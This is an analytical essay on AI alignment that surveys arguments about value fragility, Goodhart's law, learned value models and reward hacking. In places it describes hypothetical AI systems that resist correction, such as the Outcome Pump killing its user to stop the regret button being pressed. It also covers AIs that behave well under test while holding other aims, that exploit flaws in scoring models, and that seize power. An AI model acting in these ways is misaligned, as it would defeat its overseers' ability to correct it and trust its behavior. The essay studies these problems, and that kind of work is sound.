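Like the story of the Golem Genie, the examples assume that the machine receives its values once and keeps them forever. Grace has also questioned this assumption. If AI becomes a large part of the world's systems gradually rather than suddenly, and people can still modify it and build new versions, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. The world already has many corporations, political movements and strange individuals whose aims differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure keep most of them roughly in line.

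Those controls work partly because no one is much more powerful than everybody else combined. Even the strongest governments have not eliminated dissent. An AI could become that powerful, slowly or quickly, and people might not notice an error until they could no longer fix it.

A device for correcting mistakes is also part of the design, so it can fail too. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button. Every wish automatically gives a huge negative value to futures in which the user presses it, so the Pump should avoid doing anything the user would regret that much. When the user reaches for the button, a flaming beam falls from the sky and crushes them before they can press it, so the future still scores very well.

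A defender of correction can say that this is a bad button, because the Pump gains whenever something prevents the user from pressing it. But without the penalty for pressing it, the Pump has no reason to avoid regrettable outcomes. Whether somebody could design a better button is an open engineering problem, and the failure of "maximize pleasure" is not evidence either way.

### How different is slightly different?

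The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), looks for a formal argument that small errors in values are fatal. The closest thing he has seen is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that tracks true value in ordinary cases stops tracking it at extreme scores. He does not consider this an airtight argument that an objective must be exactly right.

Carlsmith also distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, fragility, is that a future optimized intensely for one set of values will be poor by the standards of a slightly different set. The second is that people who start with slightly different desires and convictions will still have different values after thinking everything through. Either could be true without the other. If everyone's reflection led to exactly the same values, even severe fragility would not put people in conflict.

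Carlsmith worries that the constant use of paperclips as the example biases the argument. Even half-hearted pursuit of paperclips produces almost nothing that people value, but paperclips are very far from human values, not slightly different from them. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly wrong ideas of all three. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize, and in what circumstances, before it behaved very differently from one with the right ideas.

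Some pairs of values are not fragile. Somebody who wants there to be at least one paperclip would be satisfied by a paperclip maximizer. Somebody who cares only about preventing suffering would have little objection to a universe of staples or rocks. A powerful agent may also leave other people very well off if it cares even a little about how things go by their standards and can satisfy its own wants with limited resources. Carlsmith adds that the agent would have to know how to be nice to them effectively, without mixing in its own preferences.

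A pessimist can answer that slight errors in a specification have slight effects only while the machine has few options. Bostrom's AI pleased its sponsor in ordinary ways until it could use electrodes. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization is important in such cases and regards the amount required as an open question. So a failed objective from the standard list is weak evidence about a specification that is nearly right, unless the critic also shows that the machine would search hard enough to find outcomes where the specification is wrong.

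### The dispute over literalness

Loosemore denies that a superintelligence might pursue an absurd reading of its objective, which the other critics mostly grant. The "Maverick Nanny" of his title comes from a *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, who suggested that an all-powerful computer told to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore considers such a machine logically incoherent. If it is intelligent enough to be unstoppable, he argues, it must know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that its engineers may have made mistakes. For the scenario to make sense, the machine would have to reply that it doesn't care when the engineers tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of such a mistake.

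Loosemore calls the hidden assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and finds it in Muehlhauser and Helm's idea of literalness. He thinks a machine with this contradiction in its design would notice it and rebuild itself to weigh many weak constraints together, as human minds do.

Kaj Sotala restates the objection more clearly in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*. In his example, programmers test an AI on harder and harder requests. It puts a red block on a green one, turns off the lights, writes a sonnet, and explains why a change to the first line would not scan. To do all this, it has to use a great deal of context about what the programmers want. An AI that answered a request for human happiness with dopamine drips would be ignoring so much context that it should have failed long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

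Defenders of the examples reply, as Bostrom did about the sponsor's AI, that understanding what people meant is different from caring about it. In the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a commenter points out that a machine can doubt its beliefs without doubting its goal. Suppose its goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a state recorded in its training data. Every kind of fallibility on Loosemore's list concerns the machine's conclusions about the world, so its engineers' protest gives it no reason to revise the goal.

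Good test results don't settle the matter either, because an AI might behave well in every test while holding different values from its teachers. Sotala describes a similar case in a person with almost no emotional empathy, who believed until a rather late age that people cried when hurt deliberately, to get sympathy. Despite this misunderstanding, the person was socially successful and even charming.

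The reply refutes the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't explain why designers would give a machine that understands them a goal that doesn't use that understanding. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* traces this to an assumption about timing. If an AI might improve very quickly and unpredictably, its designers have to fix its goals before it starts learning, when it understands nothing. If it learns gradually, they can pause while it is still below human level and use what it already understands to set its goals. According to the post, deep networks do allow this at sub-human levels. If so, the standard examples are good evidence about a machine whose designers write its goals in advance, but much weaker evidence about one whose designers set them later.

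Sotala, who had once argued for a more pessimistic view, concludes that Muehlhauser and Helm confused two theses. The first, which he calls the Indifference Thesis, is that an AI can be dangerous without being hostile, because it doesn't care about some of the things people care about. The second, the Difficulty Thesis, is that designers may fail to make an AI care in the right way even if they take strong precautions and aim for sophisticated goals. He thinks the failed objectives support the first thesis but not the second. He still accepts a weaker claim, that human values are harder for a machine to learn and internalize than most other concepts, but for reasons unrelated to examples like the dopamine drip. For instance, an AI might become extremely intelligent before people had finished teaching it, or extend its lessons to new situations in ways its teachers would reject.

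### Does the argument prove too much?

If a record of failures were enough to condemn direct specification, it would condemn indirect normativity too. Muehlhauser and Helm's list includes satisfying people's desires, an objective that has the machine consult human minds instead of giving it a list of goods. They expect this objective to end with everyone lying on the ground.

In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky gives another example. Programmers might tell an AI to maximize their satisfaction with its code, so that it will correct their mistakes. The AI could maximize their satisfaction best by rewiring their brains. Yudkowsky concludes that people can also "mess up" code that tells a machine to do what they mean. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers would rewire their brains before asking them. The answer depends on the design. The machine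 has to ask if asking first is a fixed step, but if approval is only a score to maximize, it has reason to obtain approval by whatever means work best.

Coherent extrapolated volition contains many such choices, including what it means for people to have thought faster, which of their wishes about themselves should count, and how much agreement is enough. A procedure that modeled a person thinking alone for a million years might describe someone who had gone mad. If (9) were about procedures for finding values instead of values themselves, the kind of evidence for it would be much the same. Critics have fewer detailed procedures to test, but that does little to support their case.

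Carlsmith raises a similar problem for the claim that value is fragile. The argument from extremal Goodhart sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be fatal, so it applies to other people as well as AIs. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless, such as endlessly repeated bliss or perfect experiences in a simulation. Utilitarians who want to maximize happiness share many values with those who want only to minimize suffering, yet the first group's ideal universe is full of bliss and the second's may be empty. Taken far enough, the argument applies even to your own future self, whose values might shift a little after a book or a love affair.

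Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either, but something has to stop the argument before it reaches that conclusion. A natural candidate is the claim that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Coherent extrapolated volition also needs this claim to be at least partly true. Carlsmith calls the idea that such agreement would be robust a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

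Defenders of indirect normativity can fairly reply that a procedure can repair some of its own mistakes. If designers leave boredom off a list of values, the rest of the list won't make up for the omission. If they make a small mistake in describing the extrapolation, the extrapolated people may still notice it and want it fixed, and a machine that acts on their wishes will fix it. This works only if the mistake leaves those people able to notice it and willing to object, which they wouldn't be if the procedure made them content with anything.

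Defenders can also say that people differ from one another much less than they might differ from an AI, because they share brains, genes and ways of growing up. Carlsmith himself thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. But anyone who relies on this accepts that somewhat different values can still lead to a good future, and someone who writes a careful direct specification can ask for the same tolerance. The case for the indirect method then has to rest on self-repair, on the information already present in human minds, or on Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty, and more examples of failed objectives would not strengthen any of these.

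## The case that learned models of human values escape the argument

In every standard example, somebody writes the objective by hand. Language models instead come to represent human values when developers train them to predict a vast amount of human writing, then tune them to answer questions. The resulting models will reject a plan to freeze everyone's face into a smile, although nobody programmed a definition of happiness. If such a model can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, people may already have a usable statement of their values, stored in the numbers that make up the trained model.

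Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) bases this case on the behavior of OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett inferred that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

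Barnett distinguishes a value function from an understanding of human values. A machine might understand those values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing, while a value function gives people a score they can read, check and build into another system. In the comments on the post, he endorsed a rough plan in which such a model grades another AI's attempts at tasks and developers train that AI on the grades. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working. The plan assumes a solution to inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained AI to pursue the objective its developers trained it on.

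### Knowing values and caring about them

The post was aimed at Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and all three objected. Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The difficulty, he said, was getting the right values into the machine's preferences, which is separate from getting them into its predictions. Soares pointed to the abstract of his earlier paper on value learning, which warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

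Barnett complained that his critics were answering a claim he had explicitly disowned. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. He claimed that MIRI's writers had thought it hard both to specify a function that matches human judgment and to get a machine to pursue it, and that the first task now looked much easier. He cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the example of the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares's first explanation was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also cited an Arbital page that said a function that took a complete physical description of the universe and returned the universe's true value would "probably" solve the whole problem.

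These passages support Barnett's account of the history, since they present specification as a difficulty, but they do not show that GPT-4 removed it. The function on the Arbital page has to be right about any universe that a superintelligence might create, while GPT-4 gives sensible answers about situations that people describe in words. Someone who had worked on MIRI's write-ups of the cauldron example explained that its point was how strangely hard it is to define preferences over whole states of the world so that maximizing them fills a cauldron without serious damage, not that machines misunderstand "fill". A model that understands the request does not supply that definition.

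Another commenter thought that by "human values" Barnett meant what people tell you when you ask them, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after something like coherent extrapolated volition. Language models are good evidence that machines can learn the first, but much weaker evidence that they can learn the second.

### Is a trained model a direct specification?

Suppose developers train a network to score descriptions of outcomes and then freeze it. The network is then a fixed rule that assigns a number to every description without further human input, so its scores stay the same if people change their minds. In these respects it is a direct specification, a utility function defined by billions of numbers.

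But the developers chose only the data and the training method. That procedure produced those numbers, and with them the network's values, so the network looks like a case of indirect normativity. However, Muehlhauser and Helm wanted a procedure that would leave room for moral progress, and a frozen network reproduces the judgments people already make, including their mistakes. It arguably belongs in neither category.

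The verdict on conclusion (c), that every direct specification fails at any length, depends on whether the network counts as a direct specification. If it does, (c) has a possible counterexample. Defenders of (c) can no longer object that people could never write anything so long, because nobody has to write it. They would need evidence that trained models fail, which the stories about smiles and dopamine drips do not provide.

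If the network is indirect, (c) still holds, and Barnett's evidence fits it. Barnett concludes that the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn human values instead of having them programmed in. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which he quotes, recommended learning for the same reason and made the same comparison to recognizing cats that Arbital uses. But (c) then rules out much less than it seemed to, because someone who gives up on writing down values can use ordinary machine learning instead of an elaborate extrapolation of humanity's wishes. The same is true if the network is neither direct nor indirect, since those were then never the only two options.

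The indirect label fits Bostrom's complaint better, because he objected to designers having to express their values in code, and training spares them that work. But the label does not make the network safe, because a frozen network can still be a fixed objective with a flaw nobody has noticed, which is the problem the failed objectives were meant to illustrate.

Trained models also complicate conclusion (b), which covers short, hand-written objectives. One participant in the debate summed up Barnett's position as a single line of code that tells the machine to call GPT and ask what is good. Another replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves anything. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while an AI could consult a built-in model at every step.

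The line of code is short only because it refers to something enormous, as the definition of coherent extrapolated volition refers to human minds. Its shortness is therefore no evidence that values are simple. But it shows that a short text can supply the information it lacks by referring to something that contains it, so the complexity of value cannot establish (b) for texts of this kind. Soares's doubt is about the source of that information. He denied that ordinary people can directly name anything that would be safe for a superintelligence to optimize, which would mean that a model matching ordinary people could not do so either. Careful people might do it indirectly, by describing a procedure.

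As a test, Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. In 2023, he did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He conceded that the test would measure the relevant ability only tangentially.

### How well models match human judgments

The least demanding use of a learned model is judging ordinary cases for a person who describes the situation, reads the verdict and can reject it. An early test of this use was Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from existing datasets labeled by crowdworkers. Most of those workers were educated people in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field.

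*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, objects that it is unclear what a representative sample of moral situations would be. The paper also finds other kinds of judgment mixed in with the moral ones. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is medical advice, and its verdict on drinking coffee as a Mormon was "you shouldn't", which reflects a religious rule.

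General-purpose models now have a broader scope than such specialized systems, and their agreement with people improves with size, though slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of them judged 10,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the victims' ages and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto measured how strongly each factor influenced a model's choices, then compared the results with those of an earlier experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries.

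The distance D between a model and the human average fell with the model's size S roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times larger was about 21 percent closer to people, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained only half of the variation in distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, especially the small ones. But a model with a perfect score on this test could still have flawed values. One of the nine factors is social status, and a model that matched people exactly would give it the same weight they do, even if they would be ashamed of that on reflection.

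A different test shows the opposite trend. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgments rest on several foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people in which foundations they relied on, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Both results can be right because they concern different questions and different groups of people, and together they suggest that no single number measures how closely a model matches "human values".

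Models can also agree with people's average moral ratings while disagreeing about the reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models to judge a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In the main comparison, with 125 people, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character across these four versions correlated with the human ratings at 0.90 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

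Wu and Dreher point out that the correlations rest on only four averages. One small model reached 0.92 even though it gave almost identical ratings to a doctor who stayed silent and one who went to the newspaper (4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale). The models' ratings of the doctor's motives also differed from people's. Reporting the fraud left people's ratings of the doctor's desire to help others essentially unchanged (a shift of −0.01 points), but raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. It also made people more inclined to suspect hostility toward a colleague, but had no consistent effect on the models' ratings of hostility. In four of the five models, suspected hostility was also less strongly linked to the judgment of character than it was in people.

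Such a model may match people's judgments of typical whistleblowers but misjudge one who acts mainly out of spite. All five models are older than the best now available, but a better average score would not show that newer models avoid this error.

The wording of a question matters as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models agree with people much better in some languages than in others, and that asking a model to adopt a persona shifts its verdicts. Models also tend to exaggerate people's preferences, so where people lean one way on a dilemma, a model may choose that side almost every time. This hardly matters for finding out which option most people prefer, but an objective also has to get the strength of each preference right, or the machine will make bad trade-offs.

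*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate different kinds of good. In its tests, models rate the morality of actions and the grammar of sentences on the same scale from −10 to 10. A scorer that mixed up the two might favor a bad plan because it was described well.

Even so, Barnett's standard was an ordinary person's judgment, and current models probably come close to it on familiar questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that people find models' moral advice comparable to or better than that of professional ethicists, although training mostly on English text can skew models toward Western values. But researchers can measure agreement only on questions people have already answered. Nobody has surveyed people's opinions on a galaxy of digital minds, and a superintelligence might have to choose between several such galaxies.

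### The score as a target

A model that judges well when people ask it questions may still be dangerous to maximize. Suppose it badly misjudges one plan in 10,000. Someone who asks about 100 plans has only about a 1 percent chance of encountering a mistake. A maximizer that compares a billion plans will encounter about 100,000 mistakes, and it will choose a greatly overrated plan if that plan scores higher than every good one. This kind of overoptimization is a familiar problem with the reward models that developers use in training.

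Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, described such a failure in the discussion of Barnett's post. Suppose an AI's goal is to produce whatever a scoring model would rate highly. It then reads a paper containing an adversarial example, a text that the model scores very highly although it is plainly harmful or dishonest. The AI now has reason to produce that text, even if its training ended long ago and nobody is grading it.

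One commenter pointed to evidence that neural networks given inputs far outside their training data tend to spread their guesses evenly instead of pursuing some bizarre new goal. This is reassuring about strange inputs that turn up by chance, but a maximizer searches for the inputs that score highest and passes over those with middling scores.

A language model scores a description of the world, which leaves things out, whereas the function on the Arbital page takes the physical universe itself as input. One commenter suggested that an AI that only has to convince you your mother is safe could simulate a phone call from her. David Krueger, another participant, argued that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot, because a robot has many more opportunities to exploit any difference between its values and ours.

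Barnett accepts much of this. He acknowledged that "weird bugs" might appear if a superintelligence optimized a human-level specification to the extreme, and hoped that millions of well-behaved AIs of roughly human ability would help solve that problem first. His argument shows that a learned value function would be a far better starting point than "make people smile", but not that it would be safe to maximize. Grace's comparison with faces suggests that the function's mistakes would be subtler than a missing nose.

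Yudkowsky's worry has shifted in a similar direction. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explained why he and Soares put little weight on the old fragility argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He used to expect an AI that has almost every human value but lacks, say, music and freedom. He now expects training to get some values roughly right in familiar situations, but the highest-scoring outcomes in unfamiliar ones to be nothing like what the developers hoped for.

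### An agent that acts on what it has learned

Language models not only score outcomes but also write code and carry out tasks, mostly as their users intend. Barnett relied on this behavior when he restated his argument a year after the post. He recalled that around 2015, people expected an AI to pursue whatever goal it was given to a destructive extreme, and he said current models do not behave that way.

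Bensinger replies that he expects good behavior to be harder to instill than knowledge because, as Arbital also points out, experience corrects false beliefs but not wrong preferences. He imagines developers who want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. Training instead gives it the goal of calculating digits of pi and the belief that making diamonds is currently the best way to achieve that goal, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds. It acts just like the AI they wanted, so training has nothing to correct. Bensinger adds that an AI with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the other half, so the complexity of value multiplies the difficulty even if the AI can describe all those values accurately.

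A commenter answered that developers can supply the correction themselves. If an AI learns never to lie, but not that it may lie to Nazis, developers can penalize it for that mistake and teach it finer distinctions as it improves. This works when a wrong preference leads to behavior that developers can recognize as wrong, but it doesn't help with the AI that secretly wants digits of pi.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4's ethical behavior could be a pretense, but finds it more plausible that its training generalized well. He does not claim that smarter AIs must therefore be easy to align. Carlsmith argues that anyone who counts a model's misbehavior as evidence that alignment is hard should also count its good behavior as evidence that alignment is easier.

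Shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote a later essay on how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be. It is largely a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which they argue that training produces a tangle of alien drives that merely happen to cause good behavior. Carlsmith finds this plausible and accepts, for the sake of argument, that value is fragile under extreme optimization. But he thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power.

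If an AI uses its concepts only to rule out actions, they need to sort actions correctly, which is easier than remaining accurate when the AI maximizes them. An image classifier can recognize an unusual photograph of a cat even if the image it would rate as most cat-like looks nothing like one. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If the AI uses schmonesty to rule out dishonest actions, it is safe as long as the two concepts agree on the dangerous choices it actually faces. Even where they disagree, the result may be an odd decision rather than an attempt to take over the world. Carlsmith has seen arguments that value is fragile, but no comparable argument that this sort of restraint is fragile.

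Carlsmith lists several problems with his proposal. An AI with ambitious goals may find a way to seize power that its concept of honesty does not rule out, or it may care too little about honesty when the stakes are high. It may also behave well only until it has a real chance to rebel. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, simply because it would have more options. Carlsmith answers that developers might be able to raise an AI's abilities while it has no opportunity to do harm, then train and test it at its new level. He still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on alien motivations in a machine smarter than people.

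If an AI of this kind worked, it would have learned roughly what honesty is and would act on it, so it could follow the instruction "be honest" without the definition in code that Bostrom thought programmers would have to supply. Developers who publish constitutions for their models rely on this. Constitutions state values directly, so a safe AI that followed one would be a counterexample to (c), even though nobody had specified honesty precisely enough for a machine to maximize.

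## Does extreme optimization break every imperfect objective?

No written objective will match human values perfectly. If mathematicians proved that maximizing any imperfect objective ends in disaster, critics of direct specification would no longer need their list of examples. Conclusion (b) would follow, and so would (c) for every machine that maximizes. The proof would also count against learned and extrapolated values, since those will be imperfect too.

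Extreme optimization does not break every imperfect objective, because some are safe to maximize. Researchers have proved several theorems that specify conditions under which others lead to unlimited losses. It is harder to tell which of these conditions would hold for objectives that people might really write.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four meanings of this claim in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

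Regressional Goodhart arises whenever a proxy equals the true goal plus some noise. Choosing the highest scores means choosing partly for noise, so the true value of the winners is predictably lower than their scores. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that picks players by height alone will get fairly good players but not the best ones. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is often mild, and someone who knows how noisy the measure is can allow for it.

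In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its connection to the goal. A teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, but the students learn no more. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. According to a story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

In extremal Goodhart, a proxy stops tracking true value at extreme scores. Carlsmith connected this kind of Goodhart failure with the fragility of value. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why it happens. The proxy may be a simplification that fits only the familiar range, like a straight line drawn through a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship between proxy and value may change beyond some point, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

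The standard examples of failed objectives are mostly extremal failures, though the kinds of failure overlap. Smiling accompanies happiness in familiar situations, but a powerful machine can create situations where it doesn't. If the machine does this by freezing people's faces into smiles, it also manipulates the measure directly, which is a causal failure.

*Embedded Agency* compares the regressional kind to interpolation (estimating between known points) and the extremal kind to extrapolation beyond them. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because a system's behavior can change suddenly as it becomes more powerful. For example, Bostrom describes an AI that pleases its sponsor until it can use electrodes.

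### Two goods and a budget of 100

The harm from a bad proxy depends on people's true values as well as on the proxy. Suppose people value two goods, a and b, which each cost 1 per unit, and have a budget of 100. A machine whose proxy counts only a will spend the whole budget on a and leave b at zero.

If true value is √a + √b, the best division is 50 of each, worth about 14.1. The machine's choice is worth 10, about 71 percent as much. If true value is log a + log b, the best division is still 50 of each, but the loss is unlimited because log b falls toward minus infinity as b approaches zero.

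| a | b | √a + √b | log a + log b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | −∞ |

If true value is a + b, the machine loses nothing. The same proxy with the same omission can therefore be harmless, wasteful or ruinous, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the goods combine. In the logarithmic case, most of the damage comes from losing the last unit of b, so a machine that had moved 40 of b's original 50 units to a would still look fairly successful.

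The word "unlimited" partly reflects the choice of scale. Since log a + log b equals log(a × b), the sum of the logs ranks the possible divisions in the same order as the product a × b. The machine's choice is worth minus infinity under the sum and zero under the product, but it is the worst division available under both.

A proxy that includes both goods isn't necessarily safe. The proxy 1.01a + b gives them almost equal weight, but a machine maximizing it still spends the whole budget on a, because each unit of a always scores slightly more. The proxy 2 log a + log b gives a twice the weight it should have, but maximizing it leads to about 67 units of a and 33 of b, with a true value of 7.7, barely below the maximum of 7.8. In this example, including diminishing returns matters far more than getting the weights right.

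### A proxy that is never far wrong

One kind of imperfect objective is always reasonably safe to maximize. Let V be true value and U the proxy, and suppose that for every outcome the machine could bring about, U differs from V by at most some amount ε. Call the outcome with the highest proxy score x, and the truly best outcome y. Then

V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ U(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε.

The first step holds because the proxy overrates x by at most ε. The second holds because x has the highest proxy score, so U(x) is at least U(y). The third holds because the proxy underrates y by at most ε. The machine's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best possible outcome, however hard it searches. The same bound holds under uncertainty, because the averages of U and V over an action's possible results also differ by at most ε.

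If true value runs from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never more than 3 points off, an agent that maximizes the proxy ends up at most 6 points below the best available option. This refutes the claim that every imperfect objective fails.

It also shows which errors matter. A loss greater than 2ε requires the proxy to be wrong by more than ε about either the outcome the machine chose or the one it should have chosen. When the mind without boredom replays one experience forever, its objective greatly overrates the outcome it chooses. In the square-root example, the proxy underrates the outcome the machine should have chosen. If the proxy is √a, it values the division 100 to 0 correctly, at 10, but it values 50 and 50 at only 7.1 when the true figure is 14.1.

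The bound offers protection only if the error is small everywhere the machine can reach, which for a superintelligence includes outcomes nobody has thought of. A small average error isn't enough, and neither is a small error in every case that people have tested. The bound would therefore protect the description written by Grace's hundred people only if that description stayed accurate in situations they had never known.

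The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proxy 2 log a + log b, for example, is off by several points over much of its range but still leads to nearly the best choice. An objective that is badly wrong somewhere could lead the machine to a bad choice, but its errors may lie where they don't affect the decision.

### Leaving something out

A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, comes closest to the universal claim. The model describes the world as a list of attributes, and the human's utility rises continuously with each of them. Every attribute uses up limited resources, so some combinations are impossible, and every attribute has a minimum level. A robot optimizes a proxy that omits at least one of these attributes and rises with each of the others. The robot gradually changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps increasing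 the proxy forever if there is no maximum.

The main condition is that for any level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, the robot will eventually push utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem also shows that if the condition fails, a robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

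The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states with utility of at least u. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. Reducing the omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one that the proxy includes produces another possible state with a higher proxy score. This new state must have utility below u, because the first had the highest score of all those with utility of at least u. A robot that keeps raising its score therefore has to end up in a state with utility below u. The omitted attribute's minimum has to be low because otherwise there might be nothing left to take away.

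Diminishing returns are enough to produce the main condition in many cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this when utility and cost are sums of separate terms, the cost of another unit never falls below some positive amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost never rises and eventually shrinks toward zero. The minimum also matters. Both versions of the two-good example have diminishing returns, but in the square-root version, losing all of b cannot push the total below 10.

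Within the model, the loss follows whichever attributes the proxy leaves out and whatever method the robot uses, so the theorem supports the word "every." Outside the model, it supports much less, because it doesn't cover an objective that includes everything people value but describes some of it slightly wrongly. Grace's distinction between a missing nose and a slightly misshapen one applies here, because the theorem covers only omissions.

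Another assumption is that getting more of one thing always uses resources that could have produced something else. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) points out that this rules out improvements that benefit everything at once, which do occur. The objection is weaker for a superintelligence, because a maximizer will presumably make all of those improvements and then face trade-offs.

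But the assumption also excludes cases where the machine needs an omitted good to get the goods it counts. Petersen's maximizer of usable paperclips, for example, had reason to spare some paper and people. A short, incomplete objective could do little harm if achieving it happened to require most of what people value. The theorem doesn't rule out such an objective, though nobody has produced one.

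The loss also depends on letting the robot optimize a fixed proxy without further intervention. In the same model, people gain if the robot keeps every attribute the proxy leaves out at its current level. They can also gain by revising the proxy at regular intervals, if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough and doesn't interfere with the revisions. Combining both methods leads to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes.

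### Ranking some pair of options wrongly

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter test for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, that earns a high numerical reward. The paper calls a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. An unhackable proxy may rank two unequal policies as equal, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

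Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot must either clean each room or leave it, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value depends on their size. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together a higher score than the kitchen alone, though they are worth less in total.

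The main theorem applies when the robot can vary the probabilities of its actions continuously. On any such range of policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. Even the proxy for the attic and bedroom can be hacked if the robot can act randomly. The owner prefers a robot that always cleans only the kitchen, which earns 1 point, to one that cleans only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, which earns 0.5 on average. The proxy reverses that ranking because it gives the first robot 0 and the second 0.5. The theorem still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies.

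If the robot has only a finite set of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. We can find one by gradually adjusting the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. The adjusted reward then differs from the true one but hasn't reversed the ranking of any pair.

The first theorem covers every imperfect proxy that gives any guidance, but the failure it proves can be trivial. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and 0.9 for the kitchen. The proxy is hackable because it scores a 95 percent chance of cleaning the attic higher than a certainty of cleaning the kitchen. Yet a robot that maximizes it cleans all three rooms, as the owner wants.

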